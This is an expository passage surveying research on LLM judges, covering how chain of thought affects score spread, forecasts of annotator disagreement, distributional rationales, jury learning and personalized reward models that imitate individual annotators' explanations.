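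On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. When GPT-4o had to choose the better of two responses, the average fell from 0.065 to 0.002. The spread also shrank in every comparison using Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

The lost spread contained useful information. When the researchers used the average score instead of the most likely one, judges that didn't explain their scores were more accurate than judges that did in 30 of 40 cases. But most models did need the explanation when they had to name the better response directly. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result doesn't contradict the later finding that judges trained to reason beat scalar reward models.

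Part of the narrowing comes from how the researchers measured it. Each model wrote one explanation, and its scores then depended on that text. The full variance of a judge's scores has two parts:

total variance = average variance after a given explanation + variance between the average scores that different explanations lead to

With chain of thought, they measured only the first part. Suppose a judge argues for the short necklace response in 60% of runs and ends up 95% sure of it. In the other 40%, it argues for the long response and ends up 95% sure of that. Each run looks nearly certain, but across all runs the short response gets a probability of

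0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

A developer could recover this split by running the judge many times, but somebody who reads a single rationale would never see it.

The spread of a model judge's own judgments is a poor guide to human disagreement. On 961 MT-Bench pairs with several human votes, the correlation between the spread of GPT-4o's judgments and the spread of the votes was at most 0.27, with or without an explanation. On HelpSteer2, the spread of GPT-4o's scores was somewhat related to how much annotators disagreed about a response's correctness (0.36), but not about its verbosity (−0.01). Wang and colleagues also tested HelpSteer2-Preference and found no relationship.

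### Asking for a forecast of the votes

A developer can instead ask the judge what share of annotators would choose each response. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), Ni, Fan and colleagues compared ordinary chatbots that answered immediately, the same chatbots with chain of thought, and reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

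The researchers tested five model sizes, with and without examples in the prompt. They obtained the share for each label either by asking the model to state a percentage or by asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. In all, they tested 60 setups on hate speech, three kinds of emotion and the HelpSteer2 preferences. The prompts included the original annotation guidelines and told the model to consider why people might disagree.

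If p is the share of annotators who chose a label, the variance of the votes is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and zero for a unanimous vote.

variance correlation = correlation between p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) across items

distributional distance = average of |p − q| across items

Variance correlation measures how well the model predicts which items people disagree about. It doesn't show whether the model has reversed the majority and minority views, since a forecast of 40% has the same variance as a true share of 60%. Distributional distance does detect this reversal.

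Asking a model to state a percentage worked much better than counting its repeated answers, so the main results use stated percentages. The researchers also selected high-disagreement items, on which at least two annotators had opposed the majority. On these items, the reasoning models came closer to the human shares than the ordinary chatbots in only 18% of comparisons, but chain of thought improved the ordinary chatbots' forecasts in 70% of comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models were slightly closer to the human shares than the ordinary chatbots, so their weakness was specific to contested items.

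To find out why, the researchers read 40 items on which the largest reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart gave very different forecasts. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model took into account how people from different backgrounds might react. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage the reasoning model's approach. Making the reasoning models reason for longer didn't significantly help on the contested items.

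The results for HelpSteer2, the only preference data in the experiment, are less impressive than the win rates suggest. The figures for chatbots and reasoning models are averages over the five sizes, without examples in the prompt:

| Method | Variance correlation, random pairs | Distance, random pairs | Distance, high-disagreement pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, immediate answer | 0.143 | 0.254 | 0.272 |
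| Chatbot, chain of thought | 0.177 | 0.250 | 0.202 |
| Reasoning model | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| Small model trained on human votes | 0.003 | 0.269 | 0.094 |

On the high-disagreement pairs, between a third and a half of annotators chose the less popular response. A program that always answered "50%" would therefore miss by no more than 0.17, which is less than the average error of any of the chatbots or reasoning models. The small model may have learned to do little more than answer close to 50%. It did very well on those pairs, but its variance correlation shows that it could barely identify which pairs people disagree about. Chain of thought identified them slightly better than the other methods, although its correlation of 0.177 is still weak.

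Distributional distance is also a plain-distance penalty, so when few people have voted it rewards overconfident forecasts, which squared error doesn't.

### How reasoning can narrow scores and improve forecasts

The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Wang and colleagues measured how much a judge's own scores varied, whereas Ni and colleagues measured how well a model predicted people's votes. A judge can predict with complete confidence that 60% of annotators prefer the short necklace response. Writing out the considerations may increase the judge's confidence in its own choice and also bring up reasons why someone else would choose differently.

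Reasoning influences a model's top answer much more than how it divides the remaining probability. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 human labels per item. In 19 of 21 comparisons, the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers were closer to the human distribution after it reasoned than before. On one of the three sets of items, this happened even though most of the models became worse at picking the most popular answer.

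The researchers then gave each model the reasoning that the other models had written. On the same items, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution. The choice of model to read the text explained 83% of the variation in distance. When they cut the texts short, they found that most of their influence on accuracy came near the end, where a model usually states its conclusion.

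They calculated probabilities by dividing each answer's raw score by the total, which makes the distributions look flat. Scores of 20, 18 and 15 would become 38%, 34% and 28%, while the usual method would give 88%, 12% and 1%. They report that the usual method led to the same conclusions, but the improvement is still hard to compare with the narrowing Wang and colleagues found.

If a text's conclusion has this much influence, a judge that ends its analysis with "so the short response is better" will probably estimate the minority's share poorly. Ending with the shares themselves would make more sense. Chen and colleagues didn't test different endings, so this is a guess.

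### Predicting the split from people's explanations

Explanations seem to help more when they come with a few real votes. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024), an early test of this, found that a few human explanations bring a model's predictions closer to the human distribution. It also found that predicted distributions with similar distance scores could differ greatly, and that models trained on them behaved differently.

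Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, asked whether a language model could write the explanations instead. They used 341 language inference items for which they had four annotators' labels and explanations, as well as 100 other people's labels to predict. The KL divergence between GPT-4o's predictions and the 100 labels depended on what the prompt contained:

| Added to the prompt | KL divergence |
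|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.265 |
| One model-written explanation for each possible label, no human labels | 0.252 |
| Four annotators' labels, with their own explanations | 0.187 |
| The same four labels, with model-written explanations | 0.192 |

Model-written explanations were almost as useful as human ones when they accompanied real labels. The comparison doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because none of these prompts contained the four labels alone. GPT-4o may have benefited mainly from seeing how four people voted.

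The second row is a reason for caution about having a judge write one paragraph for each side. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar approach because a rationale written after a verdict usually reflects only that verdict. But a model can argue for almost any answer on request, so the existence of an argument is weak evidence of how many people accept it. With Llama 3, adding one explanation per label made the predictions worse, probably because it made the labels look equally popular.

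Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Threading the Needle*, instead looked for arguments that a model had already considered while reasoning. In one example, Ash retakes a failed test and passes, and the question is whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. DeepSeek-R1 discussed all three before choosing "accomplished". To extract each statement for or against an answer, the researchers used language models and a program that divides text into clauses. They then gave these statements to a smaller model, which ranked the answers by plausibility.

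On language inference items, the extracted statements raised the correlation between the smaller model's ranking and the human ranking from 0.51 to 0.64, while human explanations raised it to 0.79. The predicted shares improved much less, with KL divergence falling only from 1.00 to 0.95. Statements in favor of an answer were more useful than statements against one, partly because the models were often vague when they rejected an answer. A judge writing about the necklace pair should therefore explain what the long response's supporters like about it, not just list complaints about the short one.

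### Responses that most people would accept

A split vote can also exaggerate how much people disagree. Annotator 1 prefers the long necklace response but might be happy with the short one too, which a forced choice between the two can't show.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked twenty Malaysian participants to judge responses to 107 prompts about local life. Three participants judged the three responses to each prompt. They marked each response as acceptable or not, accepting as many as they liked, and gave a short reason. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each had the support of two or more participants. A procedure that keeps only the most popular response would discard the other supported responses.

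One prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company. All three participants accepted a response with practical advice about corporate life, and two also accepted a response about the tension between national identity and business communication. Training a reward model only on the winner would omit the support for the other response. For 41% of prompts, two or more responses tied for first place.

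Chua and colleagues interpret the discarded responses as evidence of different cultural and historical viewpoints, but the 79% figure doesn't establish that. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for distinct viewpoints, but the researchers present only a few as examples. The researchers also didn't train a reward model, so the study doesn't show what a chatbot would lose.

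The result still shows that naming one winner can hide broad acceptance of another response, whatever the reasons. A distributional rationale can report that acceptance if annotators separately judge whether each response is acceptable. For the necklace pair, a judge might then write that 60% of people prefer the short response but nearly everyone would accept either. A developer would treat that pair very differently from one where 40% of people find the winning response unacceptable.

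### Whose views the shares describe

One objection to reporting shares is that they depend on who voted. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that asked young Malaysians whether to keep special privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) or treat all races and religions equally. Nationally, 49% favored the privileges and 48% favored equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A dataset's majority view would therefore depend on which of these groups its builder mainly recruited from.

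Shares also changed between groups of annotators in language inference. Chen, Liu and colleagues found 15 items that appeared in four datasets with different annotators, which allows 90 comparisons between pairs of datasets. Only 2% of the comparisons gave identical shares, and 43% gave the same ranking of the labels. The changes in ranking are more worrying than the low rate of identical shares, because some groups were so small that their shares could rarely match. Four votes can produce only multiples of 25%, and five votes only multiples of 20%, so their shares match only when both groups unanimously choose the same label.

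More votes would reduce the part of this variation due to chance, but wouldn't settle whose votes should count. A judge can at least name the group and the number of people behind its estimate, as in "60% of 100 English-speaking crowdworkers". A majority label depends just as much on who voted, and its users can't tell how close the vote was. The considerations in the rationale also depend less on who is sampled than the shares do. If a different group preferred the long necklace response, some people would still want factors to compare and others a quick answer.

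### Why a head count is not a reason

Another objection is that popularity doesn't justify a verdict, whether the judge reports a majority or an exact share. If 60% of annotators preferred a response because they missed an invented fact in it, their preference would not make the response better.

This is correct, and it is why the shares can't replace the other three parts of the rationale. The considerations are what someone might find convincing, but the shares are useful evidence when a decision depends on what people are likely to want. For example, a developer who has to choose a default answer length for unknown users needs to know whether the split is 60 to 40 or 95 to 5.

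Reporting the shares also prevents false balance. A rationale with one paragraph for each side makes a dispute look even, although one side may include only one person in twenty. But because of the discursive dilemma, a judge shouldn't work out the verdict from separate percentages for each reason. It should keep track of which combination of reasons each annotator held.

### Whether training needs a single signal

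Developers can train on a distribution of verdicts without treating any one of them as correct. Training needs a single signal, and squared error and KL divergence both provide one by scoring the whole distribution with one number.

Chen, Peng and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify language inference items, using GPT-4o's predicted distributions as the training labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, RoBERTa scored 0.52 when GPT-4o was given only the items, 0.60 when it was also given four human labels with model-written explanations, and 0.62 when humans wrote the explanations. Training on the full distributions of 100 human labels gave 0.65. The predicted distributions were therefore usable for training, and better predictions produced a better classifier.

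A distribution of views is harder to use for training a chatbot, because the reward model has to score one response above another. A developer can use a rule to calculate these scores from the distribution. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, but 30% find A unacceptable and only 5% find B unacceptable. A developer who wants to please the most people would reward A, and one who wants to upset the fewest would reward B. If the dataset has only majority labels, its builder has already made this choice for everyone who uses it.

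The rationale is a harder problem, because rewarding a judge for accurate shares and good coverage doesn't ensure that its reasons have anything to do with its shares. It could guess "60%" from the length of the responses and then write plausible arguments for both sides. In the experiment with swapped reasoning texts, the text had little effect on how closely the models matched the human distribution, so this is a serious possibility. However, that experiment used the models' probabilities, so the result may not hold for a judge that writes down a percentage.

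A developer could test for this by changing a detail of the prompt that should affect the estimate. If the necklace prompt also said "I'd like some detailed advice", the judge's estimate for the long response should rise, and its rationale should mention the request. If only the rationale changed, it would not explain the estimate. None of the experiments above trained a judge to write complete distributional rationales, so it isn't known how well one would do on such a test.

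### Where a distribution is worth explaining

Distributional rationales are most useful to people who set policy for many users. If annotators split over a refusal, such as the one about the game of overthrowing the government, the developer can use the rationale to see whether they read the rule differently or disagree about the rule itself. People who run benchmarks could also use these rationales to find divisive prompts.

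They can also show what a chatbot should ask. If people's judgments of the necklace responses depend on how much help the buyer wants, the chatbot could give a short answer and offer more detail, which might suit more people than either original response.

Explanations of a distribution of views are less useful when one response contains an error that anyone can check. A judge that found a bug in a program wouldn't improve its report by estimating how many annotators had noticed it. These explanations also cost more, because a developer needs several votes and several sets of reasons for at least some of the pairs. And if the chatbot's user is already known to be Annotator 1, who likes detailed advice, the preferences of the other 60% hardly matter.

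## Explaining one annotator's viewpoint

When a judge works for a known user, it can write its rationale from that user's point of view. For Annotator 1, it would identify which necklace response Annotator 1 would prefer and explain why. The rationale fails if the reasons it gives aren't Annotator 1's, even if they are sound.

### How a model learns about one person

Conditioning a model on a person means giving it information about that person, so that it can produce different outputs for different people from the same pair. Developers have four main ways to do this:

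| Method | What the model gets about Annotator 1 | What it needs for a new annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Identity embedding | A list of numbers that training adjusts to fit Annotator 1's votes | Further training |
| Past examples | Earlier pairs with Annotator 1's verdicts, and sometimes the reasons, in the prompt | A few votes |
| Value profile | A written description, such as "wants factors to compare before making a choice" | A few votes or an interview |
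| Separate fine-tuning | A copy of the model, or a small add-on, trained only on Annotator 1's answers | Hundreds of votes |

*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) gives a simple example of the first method. Its data are 35,108 tweets that 23 annotators labeled for moral themes such as fairness and loyalty. A model shared across annotators scores each possible label for a tweet. In the simplest version, the model also learns one number per label for each annotator and adds it to that label's shared score.

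The same idea would work for the necklace pair if the added number applied to a property of the responses, such as length. Suppose the shared model gives the long response a 40% chance of winning, which is a gap of −0.41 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If Annotator 1 leans towards longer responses by one point, the gap becomes 0.59 and the chance rises to 64%. If another annotator leans towards shorter responses by one point, the chance falls to 20%.

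A fixed lean can't represent a person who wants detail about gifts but not about the weather. Ren and Mitchell's team therefore also tried giving each annotator separate weights for 256 features of the text. On a scale where 100 is perfect, predictions of individual labels scored 62.6 with no information about the annotator, 66.8 with the fixed lean and 72.8 with separate weights.

These numbers don't give a reader any reasons, whereas a value profile does. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had one language model read some of a person's past ratings and describe the values behind them. They trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from this description. To find out how much the description left out, they compared it with the original ratings:

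share of information kept = (loss with no information − loss with profile) / (loss with no information − loss with past ratings)

For example, if the three losses were 0.69, 0.55 and 0.49, the profile would keep 0.14 / 0.20, or 70%. The best profiles kept more than 70% on all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. Demographic details such as age and gender added little, except that political affiliation helped predict political opinions.

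The researchers also used a small set of chatbot preferences, but the results were too noisy to support firm conclusions. Still, when they grouped those annotators by profile, one description included a liking for simplicity and another a liking for nuanced and comprehensive answers. Annotators split in much the same way over the necklace pair.

### Jury learning

A model of each annotator also lets a developer choose whose views decide a verdict. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system for this and tested it on online comments that people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. It works in four steps:

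1. The developer fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by naming individuals or characteristics, such as six women and six men.
2. The system draws annotators from the dataset who fit those seats.
3. A model predicts how each of them would rate the new comment. It combines the comment's text, the annotator's identity and the groups the annotator belongs to.
4. The system averages the twelve predictions, repeats the draw many times and reports the median of the averages.

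The average error for an individual's rating was 0.90 points with a standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for everybody. It was 0.81 with a model given only people's groups and 0.61 with the full model. Most of the improvement came from modeling differences between people in the same group. The full model also made accuracy more equal across groups. The standard classifier's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while the full model's errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

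Eighteen content moderators then designed juries for a fictional platform. On average, the 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as juries with the same makeup as the dataset's annotators would have had. Their verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments. Some of that difference may come from the more accurate model behind the juries rather than the choice of jurors, and the difference doesn't show that the juries' verdicts were better.

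The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose a necklace jury has seven people who like brevity and five who like detail, and all vote that way. The short response wins seven to five, but replacing two of the seven with people who like detail would make the long one win. This shows how much the verdict depends on who sits on the jury. The system doesn't explain why jurors vote as they do, because it learns only from ratings.

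### Whether people explain things in a consistent way

A judge can learn how a person gives reasons only if the person does so consistently. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for consistent habits in VariErr, the language inference dataset in which four annotators explained each of their labels. They trained a classifier to guess which of the four had written a given answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

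The difficulty is that people who discuss the same sentences use similar words. When the classifier received the item together with the label and explanation, it was right only 41.9% of the time. The researchers therefore converted the item into one list of numbers, x, and the annotator's label and explanation into another, r. Both have length 1 when treated as arrows in space. They then removed the part of r that points in the same direction as x:

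remainder = r − (r · x)x

The classifier identified the annotator from the remainder of a single answer, rescaled to length 1, 57.3% of the time. When the researchers averaged the remainders of 50 answers by the same person, accuracy rose to 96.4%. Averaging helps because each answer reflects both the annotator's habits and the content of one item. Across 50 unrelated items, it preserves the effect of the habits and shrinks the variation due to content to about a seventh (1/√50).

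The four annotators have recognizable habits, but the test doesn't isolate their reasoning. The label was part of the input, and one annotator chose neutral more often than the others, a preference that would show up in 50 labels without any explanations. Their writing styles also differed, with one annotator writing the longest explanations and another using "I" and words like "might" the most.

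To see how much style mattered, the researchers removed everything they could predict from 20 such features, including length, punctuation and word choice. The classifier was still right 98% of the time when given groups of 20 answers. The most obvious markers of style therefore can't be the only explanation, although writers have many habits that the list would miss.

### Training a model to explain like one annotator

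Chen and Hong's team then tried to reproduce each annotator's answers. Their method, cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO), first fine-tunes a separate add-on for each person on a few hundred of that person's labels and explanations. It then trains on pairs of human answers to the same item, treating the target annotator's answer as preferred over another annotator's.

For any answer z, let gain(z) be the logarithm of how many times more probable the model has made z since the second round began. The loss is

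loss = −log logistic(β × [gain(target's answer) − gain(colleague's answer)])

where β is 0.1. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β times the gain as the reward. At the start both gains are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the target's answer ten times more probable and the colleague's ten times less, the loss falls to 0.49.

The colleague's answer isn't wrong, and it becomes the preferred one when the colleague is the target. In VariErr, the researchers paired only answers with the same label, so the model had to learn from differences between the explanations. For the necklace pair, CAPO would train Annotator 2's model to write that the long response is hard to read and Annotator 3's model to write that its detail isn't useful. A merged reference list would combine or delete these two complaints.

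The experiments used VariErr and a second dataset in which four annotators scored how closely one question paraphrased another. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The third column is the average probability that a classifier assigned to the right annotator, given 20 of the model's answers. For the last two columns, a stronger language model matched a single answer to the most similar of the four annotators' real answers to the same item.

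| Method | Correct label, VariErr | Recognized from 20 answers, VariErr | Recognized from one answer, VariErr | Recognized from one answer, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's number only | 47.2% | 23.9% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Written profile | 49.2% | 23.4% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| 50 past examples | 53.5% | 34.4% | 26.5% | 46.3% |
| Profile and examples | 54.5% | 49.4% | 28.2% | 51.0% |
| Separate fine-tuning | 63.8% | 84.5% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
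| CAPO | 62.7% | 86.7% | 32.8% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. On VariErr, CAPO improved single-answer recognition further by about 11 answers out of 400, but its labels were slightly less accurate. Only a third of its answers most resembled the right person's, compared with a quarter by chance. The gains were larger for paraphrases. Two people who read 50 VariErr examples also ranked CAPO first, fine-tuning second and prompting last, based partly on how well the answers matched the annotator's style and perspective.

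The profile's poor results may not conflict with the finding that profiles keep over 70% of the useful information, because the tests differed. Sorensen and colleagues trained a model to use the profiles and asked it to predict only ratings. Here, a small model without that training had to write its own profile and then use it to imitate someone's explanations. When Chen and colleagues repeated the prompting tests with much larger models, the gap to fine-tuning narrowed on several measures, particularly label accuracy, but imitation didn't improve consistently. Current models might narrow the gap further.

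One of the printed examples suggests that CAPO learns an annotator's kind of objection but not the specific objection. The premise is somebody saying "I guess history repeats itself, Jane", and the hypothesis is that the speaker truly thinks the earlier situation shows this. The annotator's reason was that the text doesn't specify what shows history repeating itself. The explanation CAPO generated was that the text doesn't mention what the speaker truly thinks. The researchers count this as closer to the annotator's reason than the fine-tuned version because both point to missing information, but the information they say is missing is different.

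### Did explanations make predictions more accurate?

A second experiment on VariErr seems to show a much larger benefit. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, combined a classifier that predicts each annotator's labels with a model that writes that annotator's explanation. They built two versions:

- The post-hoc explainer reads a text prompt containing the item, a description of the annotator and information about the label. In training, that information is the annotator's real label. In testing, it is the classifier's probabilities.
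- The prefixed bridge explainer also receives the classifier's internal representation of the item and annotator, converted into a form that the explainer can read as if it were extra words.

The researchers measure predictions by F1 score, which falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. An earlier classifier without explanations scored 70.5, while the two explainers scored 92.3 and 93.9. The researchers conclude that modeling explanations substantially improves predictions.

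The experiment's design doesn't support this conclusion. The post-hoc explainer has no connection through which its training could change the classifier, and the researchers froze the classifier while training the bridge, so learning to explain could not have improved the classifier's predictions in either version.

The real labels in the training prompt are an obvious possible cause of the jump in score. If they had also been in the test prompt, the explainer could have scored well just by repeating the answer. According to the paper, they weren't, and one printed explanation is consistent with this, since it ends by listing the classifier's probabilities. Other possible causes are changes to the classifier since the earlier work or a different way of scoring it. The researchers didn't retrain the old classifier under the new conditions or test an explainer without label information, so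 the cause remains unknown.

There are other reasons for doubt. Chen and colleagues' best label accuracy on the same dataset was about 64%, though they used different data splits and scoring. An explainer can also evidently write a rationale for a label that its own classifier didn't favor, since the explanation with the recited probabilities argues that the hypothesis is false, while the classifier gave its highest probability, 0.55, to neutral.

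### What is known about preference pairs

Both explanation studies use four annotators and tasks about pairs of sentences. Four people are too few to show how well the methods would work for a chatbot's users, and there is much more to say about two long responses than about a premise and a hypothesis.

The closest equivalent for preference pairs is an experiment in *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Its 32 trained annotators made 4,200 judgments of pairs from HH-RLHF and could answer "neutral". Afterwards, they watched recordings of their own screens and explained aloud what they had been thinking. A language model received up to eight of an annotator's judgments, with or without the spoken reasons, and predicted that annotator's judgments of other pairs.

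The best setup was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than the same kind of judge with no information about the person. Spoken reasons helped the most, while records of clicks and reading time often made predictions worse. The spoken reasons evidently contained something about people's standards that carried over to new pairs, even though people's accounts of their own choices may be partly confabulated. The model's task was to predict verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have given the person's reasons.

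Personalized generative reward models do write reasons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, trained a model to read a user's past choices, describe what the user probably wants in the current situation, derive weighted criteria from this and score each response. One stage of its training combines two rewards:

reward = α × (how well the evaluation covers the user's stated preferences) + β × (1 if the user's preferred response scores higher, otherwise 0)

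This improves on an outcome-only reward because a rationale that ignores what the user asked for earns a lower reward. But another language model judges the coverage, and some of the stated preferences are synthetic. The user doesn't confirm that the reasons are right.

P-GenRM can also use the histories of similar users. It averages several scores based on the user's own history, averages several more based on similar users' histories, and adds the two averages. This raised accuracy by about three percentage points, but the combined score can disagree with the user's own rationale. Suppose Annotator 1's criteria give the long necklace response 8 and the short one 6, while similar users' criteria give them 5 and 8. The short response wins by 14 to 13, but a rationale based on Annotator 1's criteria would support the long one.

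Other projects provide some of what a better test would need. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that infers a readable persona from a user's past preferences. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators choose between two responses that may leak private information, and explain their choice before seeing any AI analysis. An automated audit then checks that each explanation supports the chosen response, compares the two responses, and makes no false claims about them. With data like these, researchers could hide some of a person's explanations, have a model write explanations in their place, and ask that person which ones they accept.

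Even a perfect model of a person would make mistakes, because people don't always repeat their own choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people who judged the same pairs again after three days preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If we ignore ties, this puts a limit on prediction. Suppose a person picks their usual favorite in each pair with probability p. The chance of the same choice twice is

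p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, which gives p = 0.8

A perfect model would then be right 80% of the time. If the person is instead certain about some pairs and has no preference about the rest, the limit is 68%. The true limit for these people lies between the two, allowing for error from the small sample. When someone has no settled preference about a pair, a rationale can describe what they tend to value, but there is no stable verdict for it to explain.

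### Who gets inaccurate predictions

Models of individuals are less accurate for people with unusual opinions. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues tested 15 prediction algorithms on 46 datasets of ratings in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (October 2026). They gave each annotator a disagreement score, the average share of other annotators who rated the same text differently.

For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared width of the rating scale, or 250 on a 100-point scale. If a typical prediction for an average annotator was off by 20 points, it would be off by about 25.5 for an annotator whose disagreement was one standard deviation higher (the square root of 20² + 250).

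The number of ratings a person had supplied made no significant difference. This is surprising, because a model should learn more about somebody from 200 ratings than from five. But people who rate many texts may differ from those who rate few, which could hide a benefit from extra data. The researchers didn't test the effect of removing some of a person's ratings.

Part of the extra error may come from careless annotators, because no model can predict random clicks. The study can't separate these annotators from people with consistent but rare views.

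He and colleagues found a similar pattern using language models to make the predictions, which Lowmanstone's team hadn't done. Their model was worse at predicting people who diverged from the consensus and people who often answered "neutral". People who often answered "neutral" when judging helpfulness also tended to do so when judging harmlessness (a correlation of 0.73), so at least one of the habits that made people hard to predict wasn't random.

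The main reason to model individuals is to represent people whom the majority label ignores, but those people get the least accurate models. A judge could write a fluent rationale for Annotator 1 that only gives a typical annotator's reasons with a few words about detail added.

### Stereotypes, style and flattery

A model that knows only someone's age, gender or nationality will rely on stereotypes. Gordon and colleagues' results suggest that this is inaccurate as well as unfair, since their group-only model was much closer in accuracy to the standard classifier than to the full model. Demographics are also meaningless with very few annotators. The four people in Sarumi and colleagues' experiment each have a different combination of age, gender, nationality and education, so the model could use these details only to tell them apart.

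Using a person's own choices avoids this problem, but several different values can explain the same votes. If Annotator 1 has picked ten long responses, they may like detail, they may distrust confident short answers, or the long responses may have happened to be more accurate. A profile based on one of these explanations may be wrong about the person and still predict most of their votes. Sorensen's team suggests letting people read and edit their profiles, or write the profiles themselves. That also reduces the privacy problem, since some people won't want a company to infer their values from their clicks.

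It is harder to tell whether a model has learned someone's reasons or just their way of writing. CAPO's loss rewards any difference between two explanations, including how often each uses the word "might". When Chen and colleagues removed the features linked to style, CAPO lost some of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, especially for paraphrases, so they describe their measure as covering both reasoning and writing habits. *PersRM-R1* (2025) trains a reward model to reason explicitly about whether a response matches a user's style. This is useful for drafting emails in the user's voice, but matching how Annotator 1 writes doesn't establish why Annotator 1 prefers a response.

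A fairer test would be to rewrite the model's explanations and the real ones in the same plain language and check whether people could still match them. If the model gives the list of factors as Annotator 1's reason, deleting the list should change the predicted verdict.

A personalized judge could also show users only views they already hold. If it always writes from Annotator 1's viewpoint, Annotator 1 will never read that other people found the list hard to follow. This hardly matters for a necklace, but for a medical claim or a political argument it again raises Fleisig and colleagues' worry about personalized misinformation.

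The best reply is to personalize only the standard. Annotator 1 can decide how much detail is worth reading, but not whether gold tarnishes. Every user's rationale should give the same facts about the responses and include a serious point against that user's likely choice. Sorensen and colleagues also see a possible benefit in showing people their profiles. Someone who learns that their votes imply a certain value may decide they don't endorse it, and change either the profile or their later judgments.

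### Where one person's viewpoint is useful

A personal rationale suits choices that mainly affect one user and depend on taste, such as the length, tone or layout of an answer. It should state its evidence, so that the user can correct it. For the necklace pair, a judge with a record of 40 earlier choices might write:

You would probably prefer the long response. In 9 of the 11 cases where you asked for advice on a purchase, you chose the answer with more factors to compare. The long response lists several, and your question doesn't mention who the gift is for. But it takes longer to read, and you usually choose the shorter answer for simple factual questions.

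The last sentence limits the claim to one kind of question. Zhang and Lin's team makes the same point with the example of a user who wants brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. A profile that said only "likes detail" would be wrong when this user is driving.

Models of individuals can also help dataset builders examine a split vote. They could compare the outputs of the models for Annotators 2 and 3 on a pair, then ask the two people whether the difference is real. A developer can use predicted jurors to find which decisions depend on whose views count, then have real people vote on the important ones.

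These methods are poorly suited to refusals that affect other people. If a user wants help with something dangerous, a rationale showing that the user would prefer the helpful response is accurate but irrelevant to whether the model should help. The methods are also unsuitable for speaking for a named annotator without permission. CAPO asks for consent and anonymity, and warns that a model can exaggerate someone's habits until its output is more recognizable than the person's own writing.
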